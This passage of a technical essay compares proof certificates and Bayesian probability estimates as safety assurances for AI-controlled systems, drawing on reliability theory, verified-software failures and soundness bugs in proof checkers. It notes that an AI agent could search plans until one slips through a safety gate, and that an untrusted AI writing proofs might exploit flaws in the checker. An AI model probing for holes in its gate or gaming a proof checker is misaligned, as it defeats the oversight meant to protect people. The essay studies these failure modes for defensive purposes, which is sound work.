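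If the planner proposes a dangerous step on one run in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that the gate is imperfect, the probability of harm is at most 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000 per run.

The independence in step 3 holds by construction. A flaw in the gate is permanent and exists before the run begins, whereas whether the planner makes a dangerous proposal depends on what happens during the run. If p_B were the probability that the gate *fails on this run*, the argument would not hold, because conditions that lead the planner to make a dangerous proposal might also make the gate more likely to fail.

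With an AI agent, this also requires that the planner not adapt its plans to the gate. An agent that tries many plans until one passes may propose a dangerous step because it has found a hole in the gate. The probability of harm could then be as high as p_B, which is 1% in the example. This weaker limit holds however the agent behaves, because step 2 already assumes that an imperfect gate stops nothing. That is an advantage over a guardrail that estimates risks, because an agent can find the guardrail's small errors by searching, while a perfect gate has no holes.

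The assessor does not know p_A and p_B exactly, and her beliefs about them may be linked, so this second kind of independence has to be argued for. Suppose she thinks there is a 99% chance that the developers understood the hazards, in which case p_A is 0.001 and p_B is 0.01. If they misunderstood them, p_A is 0.1 and p_B is 0.5. Her average is then about 0.002 for p_A and 0.015 for p_B, and the product of these averages is 0.00003. The correct calculation multiplies p_A by p_B within each case before averaging, which gives 0.00051, 17 times as high. Nearly all of the risk comes from the unlikely case in which both components are less reliable because the developers misunderstood the hazards.

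Littlewood and Rushby argue that such links come only from causes common to both components, such as a shared sensor or a misunderstood requirement. They propose setting aside a probability C for these and assuming that the system is certain to fail if one is present. The bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B,

where p_A and p_B are now the assessor's averages if no common cause is present. They suggest a C of one in 100,000, which is deliberately high so that it absorbs any remaining link between the beliefs. With the figures above, the bound is about 0.00002, or one in 50,000. If both components were ten times better, the product would fall to one in ten million, but the bound would stay above one in 100,000 because of C. Littlewood and Rushby concede that this may rule out the extremely low figures that some transport systems require.

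*Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) does not assume that the beliefs are independent. Littlewood and Rushby summarise its result as multiplying the claims and adding the doubts. If an assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 0.0001 and 90% confident that p_B is below 0.0001, she can be at least 85% confident that the system's probability of failure on demand is below one in 100 million. But if she knew nothing else, the remaining 15% doubt would give a failure probability of about 0.15 under the x + y − xy formula.

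A perfect gate can still check the wrong thing. In 1997, an American Airlines Airbus A300 stalled, and a monitor on board detected roll rates above 40 degrees per second. Its designers had considered such rates implausible, so the monitor treated them as a sign of faulty data and triggered a reset. The monitor worked exactly as specified, but the plane really was rolling that fast, and the main instrument displays went blank while the pilots were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that the match between what a monitor checks and the actual hazard varies from one occasion to another, so an assessor should assign a separate failure rate to mismatches. If 2% of the planner's dangerous steps would release toxic fumes without overheating the flask, a gate that checks only temperature will miss them, and the bound, before allowing for common causes, rises from 0.00001 to about 0.00003.

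The same accident shows the harm false alarms can do. Blocking a harmless heating step wastes an afternoon, but blanking a pilot's instruments can be fatal. Littlewood and Rushby therefore calculate the risk from false alarms separately and require a higher probability of perfection where false alarms are dangerous.

### How use without failure changes the figure

In *conservative Bayesian inference*, an assessor starts from the few beliefs they can defend, updates every prior consistent with those beliefs on the observed record, and reports the worst result. The formula x + y − xy gives that worst result when there is no record.

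After even one success, the worst case can no longer be a system that always fails. To make the figure as high as possible after n successes, the suspected pfd has to be high enough to matter but low enough for the system to have survived the n demands. The worst value is close to 1/(n + 1), and a system with that pfd has about a 37% chance of surviving. When the doubt x is small, the worst-case probability of failure on the next demand is therefore roughly

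y + 0.37 × x/(n + 1).

For the four-state machine with 1% doubt, 50 harmless runs lower the figure from 0.0101 to about 0.00018. After 1,000 runs it is about 0.00011, which matches the certificate's value to two significant figures. An assessor with no prior opinion would need about 5,500 harmless runs to reach 0.00018. Most of the assurance comes from the proof and the assessor's confidence in the model, and the runs rule out the worst of the remaining possibilities.

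However long the machine runs safely, this figure never falls below y. Bishop and colleagues consider this too conservative, since most people would take a very long record of success as evidence of a very low failure rate. They show that the limit disappears if the assessor assigns some prior probability to the machine being perfect. The table gives their worst-case figures for three assessors who are all 99% confident that the pfd is at most 0.0005, but who differ in how much of that confidence is belief that the machine is perfect.

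| Demands without failure | No belief in perfection | 50% belief in perfection | 90% belief in perfection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0105 | 0.0102 | 0.0100 |
| 50 | 0.00057 | 0.00032 | 0.00012 |
| 100 | 0.00054 | 0.00028 | 0.00008 |
| 1,000 | 0.00050 | 0.00019 | 0.00003 |

Before any use, the belief in perfection makes almost no difference. After 1,000 demands, the third assessor's figure is about one-sixteenth of the first's, and her belief in perfection has risen from 90% to at least 93.7%. With enough failure-free use, any prior belief in perfection above zero will approach certainty, because any imperfect system would eventually fail. A proof is therefore most valuable when combined with a record of use, since it supplies the initial belief that the record strengthens.

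These results assume that the demands are independent and resemble future ones, and that somebody notices every failure. Salako and Muhammad (2025) note in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that even small departures from independence can greatly affect the conclusion.

Salako and Muhammad also show how much an ordinary Bayesian calculation can depend on the exact shape of the prior. With a prior that treats every probability of failure on demand (pfd) between 0 and 1 as equally likely, 4,602 demands without failure justify a 99% probability that the next 46 will succeed. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to a pfd below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. With the worst prior that fits these three probabilities, the same claim requires 46,861 demands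 without failure. Details of the original prior, which an assessor might have chosen for convenience, had replaced about nine-tenths of the required testing.

### Vehicles and classifiers

Researchers first used the method for systems such as nuclear protection software, where they considered only records without failures. Autonomous vehicles occasionally crash, so Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) extended it to records with a few failures in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. The assessor supplies three numbers: an engineering goal for the failure rate per mile, her confidence that the vehicle meets the goal, and the lowest failure rate that is physically plausible. The last is above zero because a tyre can burst on a motorway even if the software is perfect.

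The confidence in the goal comes partly from proofs. Nobody can yet prove that the neural networks that drive the car are correct, but a vehicle usually also has a simpler safety system that can stop it. Developers may be able to build this system without machine learning and verify it by conventional methods.

Suppose the regulator wants 95% confidence that the rate of fatal accidents is below one in 100 million miles. The engineering goal is one in 10 billion, and the assessor is 90% confident that the vehicle meets it. In the worst case, a vehicle that meets the goal has a rate of exactly one in 10 billion, and one that misses it has a rate just above the regulator's limit. The odds that the vehicle meets the goal start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1. Each mile without a fatal accident raises them slightly, and it takes about 75 million such miles to reach 19 to 1, compared with 300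 million under the rule of three. An assessor who began with only 50% confidence would need about 297 million miles, almost as many as the rule of three requires. Zhao and colleagues conclude that useful claims are possible for some combinations of target and prior belief, but that some targets will remain too strict to verify.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) applies the method to a classifier that either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes. The assessor starts out 90% confident that the error rate meets a very strict target. Correct decisions raise her confidence to 95%, and then the classifier makes one mistake. If the log records only that a mistake occurred, enough further correct decisions will restore her confidence. But if the log also records that the mistake was a false alarm, and she has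 assumed only that the total error rate is above zero, no number of correct decisions will restore it.

More information has made her less confident, and with good reason. Under her stated beliefs, classifiers that meet the target may occasionally miss hazards but never raise false alarms. If so, a single false alarm proves that this classifier does not meet the target. To avoid that conclusion, she needs evidence that even good classifiers make both kinds of mistake. Salako and Muhammad warn that an assessor who uses the less detailed log can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions while thinking that her method is conservative. Their scenarios use illustrative targets and do not model errors in deciding which of the classifier's decisions were mistakes.

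They also assume that the classifier is imperfect, noting that tests have repeatedly found errors in even the best pedestrian detectors. In systems that contain neural networks, perfection is therefore most plausible for the small program that checks the network, not the network itself.

### Where the probabilities come from

The main objection is that nobody knows how likely a proved program is to be perfect. Littlewood and Rushby concede that no one has experience in assessing this probability, and say they chose 1% for their example because it is very conservative. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking what fraction of similar systems with similar proofs turned out to have no safety faults after long use. But by Littlewood and Strigini's rule for a developer's record, an assessor with no other evidence would need 98 perfect programs out of 98 to reach a 99% probability that the next one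 is perfect. She would also have to decide which programs count as similar, which is especially hard for a new kind of gate around an AI agent.

Operating history also cannot show whether a program is perfect or fails so rarely that nobody has seen it fail. This matters less in practice, because both kinds of program are safe enough over any realistic period of use. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues therefore extend the two-channel argument to a component that is only "quasi-perfect".

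A related objection is that experts cannot measure their own doubt, so a figure such as 1% may be an arbitrary guess that looks rigorous. Past assessments support this worry. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where thorough and expensive safety assessments were badly wrong. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, adds that such failures are common and can happen without dishonesty. He proposes, as he did in Strigini (2023), basing the level of doubt on how often claims of the same kind have turned out to be wrong.

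Salako and Muhammad reply that formal methods for eliciting expert judgement make it more transparent and less biased, even though there is no objectively correct prior to recover. They recommend repeating the calculation with every value that seems defensible, which often shows that the choice matters less once a system has been used. For example, if the doubt about the four-state machine were 10% instead of 1%, the initial figure would be ten times as high, at about 0.10, but after 1,000 harmless runs it would be 0.00015 instead of 0.00011.

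This reply is much weaker for harms that would be catastrophic the first time. The assessor has to run the machine to gather evidence, and the early runs carry the risk she is trying to measure. With 10% doubt, the worst-case probability of at least one failure in the first 1,000 runs is about 19%, and roughly half of that is the chance of failure on the very first run. Salako and Muhammad describe a partial solution by Bishop and others, in which a manufacturer deploys vehicles in stages and expands only as the record of safe driving grows. This limits the damage from an early failure because a single car crash harms a limited number of people. It would help with an AI system only if the system's behaviour in small, low-stakes deployments were a good guide to how it would behave when the stakes were high.

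## What each assurance is worth when the world model is wrong

The x + y − xy formula treats harm as certain whenever the assessor's doubt is justified. But a wrong world model rarely makes harm certain, and more often makes the stated figure wrong by some factor. Proof certificates and posteriors fail in different ways when this happens.

### A valid proof about a different machine

The certificate for the four-state machine bounded the probability of harm at 0.00011, using a table in which the machine moves from Warning to Harm with probability 0.001. Suppose the real probability is 0.01, and the probability of moving from Warning to Stop is 0.09. The same algebra as before gives h(Warning) = 0.01/0.91, or about 0.011, and h(Normal) is a tenth of that, about 0.0011. This is about ten times the certified bound and violates the specification, which allowed 0.0002.

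The proof is still valid for the table the checker received. With the real table, the expected danger score after one step from Warning would have been 0.90 × 0.00011 + 0.01 = 0.0101, well above the 0.0011 allowed, so the checker would have rejected the certificate.

In this case, an entry that is ten times too low gives a bound that is ten times too low. Leaving out a transition can cause a larger error. The table gives a machine in Normal no chance of moving straight to Harm. If that chance is really 0.001 per step, the probability of harm per run is about 0.011, because the machine spends about 11 steps in Normal. That is a hundred times the certified bound. An engineer who writes 0.001 in a table has probably measured something and can allow for measurement error, but a zero may mean only that nobody thought of the transition.

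### What has broken verified systems

Verified software has failed mostly through omissions of this kind. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. Each system had a machine-checked proof, and the team found the bugs by reading and testing the code. Eleven concerned the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the proved program to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications. The table shows six of the assumptions that failed.

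| Assumption | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| A client's request arrives in one piece | A Verdi server crashed when only part of a request had arrived |
| The network never delivers a message twice | A Chapar server applied an old update again, on top of a newer one |
| If the server cannot open its saved data, there is none | A Verdi server restarted as if earlier operations had never happened |
| The program never runs out of memory | Code generated from Verdi's proved program crashed when another server had fallen 500,000 requests behind |
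| Nothing interrupts the verification tool | IronFleet's tool could accept an incorrect program |
| The specification requires the server to carry out each request only once | It did not. The team changed seven lines of IronFleet to switch off the protection against duplicates, and the program still passed |

IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the last gap and did not think the property they had proved included protection against it. Fonseca and colleagues still counted it as a bug because applications generally expect that protection.

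They also spent more than eight months looking for errors in the protocols, the difficult rules by which the servers reach agreement, and found none. Mature systems without proofs have many such errors, so the proofs seem to have worked where they applied. The faulty interface code was usually a few hundred lines long, and a testing toolkit aimed at it detected 13 of the 16 bugs. However, three research prototypes are a small sample, and a program interacts with its operating system in far fewer ways than a robot interacts with a laboratory.

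The Wi-Fi standard WPA2 also had security proofs. When a device joins a protected network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh encryption key. Researchers proved this handshake secure in 2005, and others proved the security of the encryption that uses the key. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* showed how to break the two together. The device installs the key when it receives the third message. If the access point gets no reply, it sends the third message again, and the device reinstalls the same key, which resets the counter that numbers its packets. The encryption is secure only if no number repeats under the same key, so an attacker who blocks the reply can force a number to repeat and decrypt traffic. The paper found that every Wi-Fi device was vulnerable to some variant of the attack, and that some versions of Android and Linux could be made to use an all-zero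 key.

The attack contradicts neither proof. The 2005 proof established that the key stays secret and that both parties are who they claim to be, and both statements remain true during the attack. The proof did not cover when the device installs the key. Windows and iOS 10 ignored repeats of the third message, which violated the standard but protected them from the main attack, although a related attack still worked on them. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* later presented the first model detailed enough to detect the attack and the first formal argument that the patched protocol meets its claimed guarantees.

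The seL4 kernel shows that a known omission can also matter. Its proofs establish that one program cannot read another's secrets through any stored data that the kernel manages. They do not cover timing, as *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) states. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (Heiser, Klein and Murray, 2019) explains that the verification has no concept of time, so it supports no claim about timing leaks. These leaks arise because processors keep recently used data in small, fast memories called caches, and how quickly one program runs depends on what another has left there.

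*Time Protection* (2018) measured cache leaks on the seL4 kernel. Two programs on an x86 processor were given separate regions of memory and cache. One program signalled by choosing among three requests to the kernel, or making none, and the other counted how often its own data had been pushed out of the cache. This carried 395 bits per second, enough to send a 128-bit key in a third of a second. On a chip from the 32-bit Arm family, for which researchers first wrote the seL4 proofs, another cache leaked about 2.5 bits per signal. An experimental version of the kernel that separates or clears the caches closed most of these channels, but one remained on the x86 processor, probably because of hardware that fetches data in advance.

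seL4's proofs stated what they excluded, so nobody had misled its users, but a user who reads "proved to enforce confidentiality" may not check the exclusions. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes a similar gap on the programmers' side of the kernel. seL4's code provably matches a formal specification, but nobody has proved that the specification matches the English manual that programmers read.

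### A posterior without the true theory

A Bayesian system can update when evidence counts against its most probable theory, which a fixed certificate cannot do. But it can only shift probability among the theories it includes. If the true theory is not one of them, the model is *misspecified*. Bengio and colleagues note that, with independent observations, the posterior then concentrates on the theories with the smallest *relative entropy* from the truth. The statistician Robert Berk published the classic result of this kind in 1966.

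Relative entropy measures how fast evidence accumulates against a false theory. Each possible observation has one probability under the true theory and another under the false one. Relative entropy is the logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second, averaged over the observations that the true theory produces.

This can go wrong in the flask example. Suppose the robot heats single drops of the mixture and records whether each one bubbles. The Stable theory gives a drop a 10% chance of bubbling, Fragile gives it 30% and Volatile gives it 15%. Volatile is true, so the real chance that the flask explodes is 60%. The relative entropy from the truth is 0.012 for Stable and 0.061 for Fragile, so if nobody has listed Volatile, the results support Stable over Fragile.

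The table starts from the earlier posteriors, and assumes that 15% of the drops bubble and that the mass cut-off is 0.01.

| | Before the drop tests | After 100 drops | After 500 drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volatile listed: average risk | 1.7% | 4.3% | 55% |
| Volatile listed: cautious bound | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Volatile missing: average risk | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Volatile missing: cautious bound | 5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

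With the complete list, the system gradually learns of the danger from the evidence, and the cautious bound is right throughout. Without Volatile, Stable has 99.9% of the posterior after 100 drops, and the cautious bound has fallen to a six-hundredth of the true risk, so more data has made the system more confident while making its risk estimate worse. Of the remaining theories, Stable's predictions about *bubbling* are closest to the truth in relative entropy, which does not depend on anything the data leave out, such as how the theories differ about explosions.

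Stable also fits the drops badly, since it predicts 50 bubbling drops out of 500 and the robot saw 75. A separate test of fit could reveal this, but Bayes' rule only compares the listed theories. The theorem behind the cautious bound remains true, as the certificate does, but it no longer applies. It requires a positive mass cut-off below δ times the prior of the true theory, which is impossible here because the true theory is not on the list and so has a prior of zero.

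A posterior handles some errors in the world model better than a certificate does. Suppose a Bayesian learner observes the four-state machine and considers only two values for the chance of moving from Warning to Harm, 0.001 and 0.02, with equal priors. The true value is 0.01, which is closer to 0.02 in relative entropy, so the learner moves towards the more cautious value and overstates the risk by a factor of two. A certificate that used 0.001 would keep understating it by a factor of ten. However, the learner needs about 420 visits to Warning, on average, to reach odds of 100 to 1. That takes about 3,800 runs, about four of which end in harm. Learning from experience is therefore much less attractive here than in experiments with drops on a hot plate.

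A misspecified posterior can also fail to settle on the best theory available. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, tested Bayesian inference on ordinary linear regression. The model assumed that the noise was equally large at every data point, but in their data it varied. As the sample grew, the posterior moved towards ever more complex models. They later showed that the standard theorems on misspecified posteriors do not apply to this model. Unequal noise is very common in real data, so this result is worrying for a system meant to model the whole world.

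*On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) gives conditions under which arbitrarily small changes to the prior and the set of models cause arbitrarily large changes to the posterior value of some quantity. The flask provides a simplified example. Stable gives the exact sequence of results from the first 100 drops a probability of about 10⁻¹⁹, as it would for almost any long sequence. Suppose someone adds a theory that predicts with certainty both that exact sequence and an explosion, and gives it a prior of one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵). After the 100 drops, the new theory is several thousand times as probable as Stable, and the estimated risk is nearly 100%.

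This is a worst case, because whoever added the theory would have to know the results in advance. A prior that halves with every bit needed to write a theory down largely prevents this, since writing out the sequence takes about as many bits as the theory gains by predicting it. Still, a small prior does not guarantee a small influence. Nor does this result favour proofs over posteriors. *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013) remarks that the problem does not seem to come mainly from Bayesian methods but holds more generally, and the certificate for the four-state machine was a hundred times too optimistic after one entry changed by 0.001.

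### A wrong definition of harm

An assurance can also fail when its world model is perfect, if its specification leaves out a kind of harm. Suppose that a new solvent leaves the chance of an explosion at 0.1% but adds a 30% chance that toxic fumes will injure someone. If the specification defines harm as an explosion, a certificate will correctly give a risk of 0.1%, and so will a posterior concentrated on the true theory. Neither figure will include the risk from the fumes.

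A Scientist AI, which keeps every plausible reading of the specification, does better here. Say it gives 80% probability to the wrong reading, "an explosion", and 20% to the right one, "any injury". The average risk is 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.30, or about 6%, so a guardrail with a release threshold of 2% would still stop the robot.

The WPA2 Wi-Fi standard gave pseudo-code that described how to process the handshake messages but not when. A system that considered both readings, one in which a device installs the key once and one in which it reinstalls the key each time the message is repeated, could have flagged the danger while the proofs were still unchallenged. But a person or a neural network would first have had to think of the second reading, and nobody published the attack for 14 years.

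A posterior over meanings therefore reduces the damage from ambiguity, but not from a harm that no reading includes. It also depends on how well the system understands language. Dalrymple and colleagues put a specification written in ordinary language and interpreted by a black-box AI system at level 2 on a scale that runs to 7. They also say that most sources of data cannot identify a person's preferences uniquely, however much data there is. Evidence may therefore never settle which reading is right. The protective reading then keeps some probability, but the guardrail may also go on blocking actions that people would approve of.

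Proofs can hedge in a similar way. The definition of guaranteed-safe AI allows a set of specifications, or a probability distribution over them, and an engineer can prove the broadest one. A proof that the robot injures nobody covers both explosions and fumes, but it needs a model of gases, ventilation and lungs, whereas the narrow proof needed only a model of the chemistry in the flask. The posterior hedges with less work for the engineer, but only because it relies on the trained network to do the same modelling.

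### Repairs to the posterior

Grünwald and van Ommen propose handling misspecification by learning more slowly. They raise the probability of the data under each theory to a power between 0 and 1, called the learning rate, and then update as usual. The result is called a *tempered* posterior. Their algorithm, SafeBayes, chooses the learning rate from the data and tends to choose a small one when the ordinary posterior fails to concentrate. They describe its results on their regression data as quite encouraging.

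In the flask example, a learning rate of 0.2 makes five drops count as one. After 100 drops, Fragile still has 3% of the posterior, so the cautious bound stays at 5% instead of falling to 0.1%. After 500 drops, the bound falls to 0.1% anyway. Tempering delays the mistake but does not add the missing theory, Volatile, to the list. If Volatile had been on the list, the same learning rate would have made the system take five times as long to recognise it.

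*Imprecise probability* replaces the single prior with a set of priors and reports the range of answers they give. Suppose an assessor keeps Stable and Fragile but reserves up to 10% for an unlisted theory. That theory can give drops any fixed chance of bubbling and can make an explosion certain. Before the tests, her highest estimate of the risk is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.005, or about 10.5%, which matches the x + y − xy formula. It rises to 29% after 100 drops and 98% after 500, because an unlisted theory with a 15% chance of bubbling fits the drops much better than Stable does. Imprecise probability is the best of the posterior repairs for this mistake, since the evidence that misled the original system now raises the estimate.

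It makes the guardrail too cautious when the list was right all along. If Stable is true and exactly one drop in ten bubbles, the highest estimate stays near 11% however many drops the robot heats, and a guardrail with a 2% threshold would never let it heat the flask. The assessor also has to restrict what the unlisted theory may predict. If that theory could predict any sequence of results exactly, it would soon outweigh every listed theory, whatever the drops did. Owhadi and colleagues suggest that learning and robustness are conflicting requirements, and this is a simple example. A system that allows for every unlisted possibility learns nothing, so the assessor has to exclude some of them, and may exclude the true one.

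### Proofs for a whole set of models

The corresponding repair for a certificate is to prove the bound for every model in a set. Suppose an engineer watches 250 visits to Warning and sees no harm. By the rule of three, she can be 95% confident that the chance of moving from Warning to Harm is below 0.012. She then looks for danger scores that work for every value up to 0.012, with the rest of the probability going to Stop. The scores V(Normal) = 0.00132 and V(Warning) = 0.0132 do, and she needs to check only the worst value:

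- From Normal: 0.90 × 0.00132 + 0.01 × 0.0132 = 0.00132, which equals V(Normal).
- From Warning: 0.90 × 0.00132 + 0.012 × 1 = 0.013188, which is below V(Warning).

The new bound on harm is 0.00132. This is above both the true figure of 0.0011 and the permitted 0.0002, so the machine correctly fails certification. If the machine were as safe as its original table indicated, the engineer would need about 1,650 clean visits to Warning to certify it. Collecting them would take about 15,000 ordinary runs, no fewer than she would need to test the whole machine without a proof. The proof saves effort if she can start the machine in Warning on a test bench.

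This is very close to the cautious bound. Both methods use data to choose a set of models that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − δ, then take the highest probability of harm in that set. A proof that covered Stable and Fragile would bound the risk of explosion at 5%, and one that also covered Volatile would bound it at 60%, the same as the cautious bounds calculated earlier for those sets.

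The methods differ mainly in how they choose the set of theories. The engineer's interval needs no prior, but it assumes that visits to Warning are independent and that the four states and the zeros in the table are correct. The cautious bound can cover theories with entirely different structures, but it needs a prior for each. The hybrid that Bengio favours, in which a verifier checks a set of theories learned from data, would combine the strengths of both methods, but it would not protect against Volatile if neither the engineer nor the network had included it.

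A large set of possible world models can still give a strong bound. To extend the seL4 proofs to timing, Heiser and colleagues propose treating each instruction's duration as an unspecified function of the state of the caches and similar components. If the kernel prevents one program from affecting any state on which another's timing depends, there is no leak, whatever the function is. The proof would then hold without anyone measuring how long instructions take.

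The protection still needs hardware on which the kernel can separate or clear all the relevant components. Sison reports that the x86 and Arm platforms his group evaluated lack some of the necessary instructions, and that a research processor built with ETH Zürich now has them. The proof is also unfinished. An abstract for the seL4 Summit (2026) describes a new approach that removed the main cause of damage to seL4's existing proofs, but further work is needed to verify that the kernel enforces the protection. Even a finished proof would not rule out a processor leaking secrets through its power consumption, temperature, sound or electromagnetic emissions.

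## Whether an outsider can check the assurance

The company that sells the laboratory robot benefits from a low risk figure, so a regulator, customer or rival may have to decide whether to accept that figure without trusting the company. These outsiders would need to check very different things in a proof than in a probability estimate.

### Proofs that travel with the program

In 1997, George Necula proposed *proof-carrying code* for people who want to run a program from a source they do not trust. The supplier creates a certificate when compiling the program and sends the two together. *Certificate size reduction in Abstraction-Carrying Code* (2010) explains that the recipient only has to check a proof, not find one. According to *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009), the recipient does not have to trust the supplier or verify the compiler.

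The certificate can be very short. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) notes that the code may carry only hints from which the recipient can rebuild the proof with little computation. Suppose a program adds up 100 temperature readings stored in slots 0 to 99, and the recipient requires that it never read outside those slots. The program keeps a counter that starts at 0. While the counter is below 100, the program reads the slot with that number and adds 1 to the counter. The hint is that the counter always stays between 0 and 100. With a few comparisons that cover every possible run, a checker confirms that the hint is true at the start, that one round of the loop cannot make it false, and that it keeps every read inside the slots.

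*Keel* (2026) applies the idea to small programs that users load into the core of an operating system. The system's built-in analysis rejects some safe programs, and Keel lets the programmer submit a proof instead. An earlier project of this kind ended after its proofs turned out to be very large. Users of two others had to trust an unverified checker, whereas Keel's checker comes with its own proof.

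Proof assistants such as Lean, the language in Yao's experiments, also require trust only in a small checker, the *proof kernel*. Yao traces this design to a program called Stanford LCF. Large libraries and search tools, now including AI models, help construct proofs, but *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) points out that nobody needs to trust them, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof they produce.

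### Certificates for neural networks

A neural-network verifier searches for an input that makes a network break a stated rule. If it finds one, anybody can confirm the violation by running the network on that input, but if it finds none, the user has only the verifier's result to rely on. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports that even the most thorough verifiers have bugs and rounding errors, which attackers can exploit, and that proving a mature verifier correct would be nearly infeasible. Some verifiers therefore produce a certificate for each result.

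Many of these certificates consist of multipliers for inequalities. Suppose a network's input x is at most 1, its output y is at most 2x, and the rule requires y to stay below 3. A violation would have to satisfy three inequalities at once:

- x ≤ 1
- y − 2x ≤ 0
- −y ≤ −3

Multiplying the first inequality by 2 and adding the other two gives 0 on the left side and 2 + 0 − 3 = −1 on the right, so a violation would require 0 ≤ −1, which is impossible. The certificate is the list of multipliers 2, 1 and 1. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time for such a check grows in proportion to the size of the inequalities. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that a problem with d variables never needs more than d + 1 non-zero multipliers, and uses exact fractions to avoid rounding errors.

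The whole proof can still be very long. A typical network follows one set of linear equations only within a small region of its inputs, so the verifier splits the inputs into many regions and needs multipliers for each. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) cut proof size by 37% to 82% on average and checking time by 30% to 88%, but reports that only a handful of attempts have been made to produce such proofs. Verifiers handle larger networks by replacing them with simpler ones that include every behaviour of the original, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) reports that existing proof-producing tools do not support this step. Verifiers that give probabilistic guarantees generally have no certificates yet, although a quantified bound on harm would often need one.

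### What the checker leaves to trust

The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for a checked proof to mean what it says. For a certificate about the laboratory robot, it includes:

- the logic and axioms in which somebody wrote the proof
- the proof kernel
- the compiler, supporting software and hardware that run the kernel
- the specification
- the world model
- the match between the system in the proof and the one in the laboratory.

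The kernel checks that the proof correctly derives the statement from the axioms. It does not check whether the specification covers the harms people care about or whether the world model is accurate. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) makes the same point about the world model. A proof about a model applies to a deployed system only if the system can do nothing that the model cannot, and arithmetic cannot settle that claim about the physical world.

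A test of lean-zip, a verified program for compressed files, shows both kinds of gap. jmason.ie (2026) quotes the tester's result that 105 million runs revealed no memory errors in the code generated from the proved program. The runs did reveal two bugs elsewhere. According to kirancodes.me, a crafted 156-byte file could make Lean's supporting software write past the end of a memory block. The other bug, which no written requirement ruled out, let a file crash the program by declaring a false size.

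A bug in the kernel itself would be worse. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) describes a *soundness bug* as one that lets the kernel certify a false statement. Because anything can be proved from a contradiction, such a bug can make any theorem provable, including one stating that a robot is safe. According to the paper, these bugs are rare but do occur. In the summer of 2026, people working with AI found several in Lean. The table also shows whether nanoda, an independently written checker for Lean proofs, would have helped.

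| Bug in Lean | What it allowed | Effect of a second checker |
|---|---|---|
| Nested types, July | A proof could bypass the kernel's type checker | nanoda did not share the bug, but one proof could exploit it together with a separate nanoda bug |
| Order of queries, September | The kernel's answer could depend on what it had checked earlier | nanoda rejected both known exploits |
| Missing type check, September | A proof could extract data that the logic treats as hidden | nanoda accepted the false proof too |
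| Overflowing counter, September | A proof could corrupt the kernel's memory on a machine with at least 18 GB free | Checkers that do not run on Lean's supporting software were unaffected |

Ramana Kumar had exploited the nested-types bug in an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. Lean's developers, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, pushed a fix an hour after receiving a report of the bug. According to Lean (2026), the bug worked even against comparator, the tool Lean recommends for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found the three September bugs with the company's internal models and reported them.

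Other proof assistants have similar problems. The developers of Rocq, formerly Coq, keep a public list of critical bugs. According to a Red Hat Bugzilla record, one bug let users prove a contradiction from version 8.20 until version 9.2.0, while Rocq reported that the proof relied on no unproved assumptions. Faults outside the kernel can also mislead a reader. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean displaying a nonsensical proof as checked because of a flaw in how it splits up text.

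The Lean project notes that the September bugs need deliberately constructed input, so they matter only for proofs from an untrusted source. An outsider has to check such proofs, and so would anyone relying on guaranteed-safe AI, which would have untrusted AI systems write the proofs. An AI that can find a long proof may also be able to find a flaw in the checker.

An outsider can take several precautions. Rute (2025) suggested on Lean's discussion forum that one party write the theorem and an untrusted party supply only the proof, so that nobody can quietly prove something weaker. He wanted a tool that compares the two statements automatically. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) recommends recording which axioms a proof uses and forbidding a command that requires trusting the whole Lean compiler. Running several independent checkers also helps, although the missing type check shows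 that they can share a mistake, as separately written programs often do.

A regulator can keep the certificate and recheck it whenever someone fixes a bug in the checker's kernel. Rechecking the proof can't fix a wrong world model, so a kernel bug is much easier to correct. For a system in the physical world, the kernel is therefore probably one of the smaller sources of doubt.

### What an outsider can check about a probability

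A Scientist AI gives an outsider a number, so there are three separate things to check:

- whether the stated posterior follows from the prior and the data
- whether the network actually computes that posterior
- whether the stated probabilities match how often things happen.

A posterior can be computed correctly and still misstate the risk. When the flask example omitted the Volatile theory, the posterior followed correctly from the prior and the drop tests, and a perfect network would have reproduced it. But that posterior put the risk of explosion at 0.1%, when the true risk was 60%.

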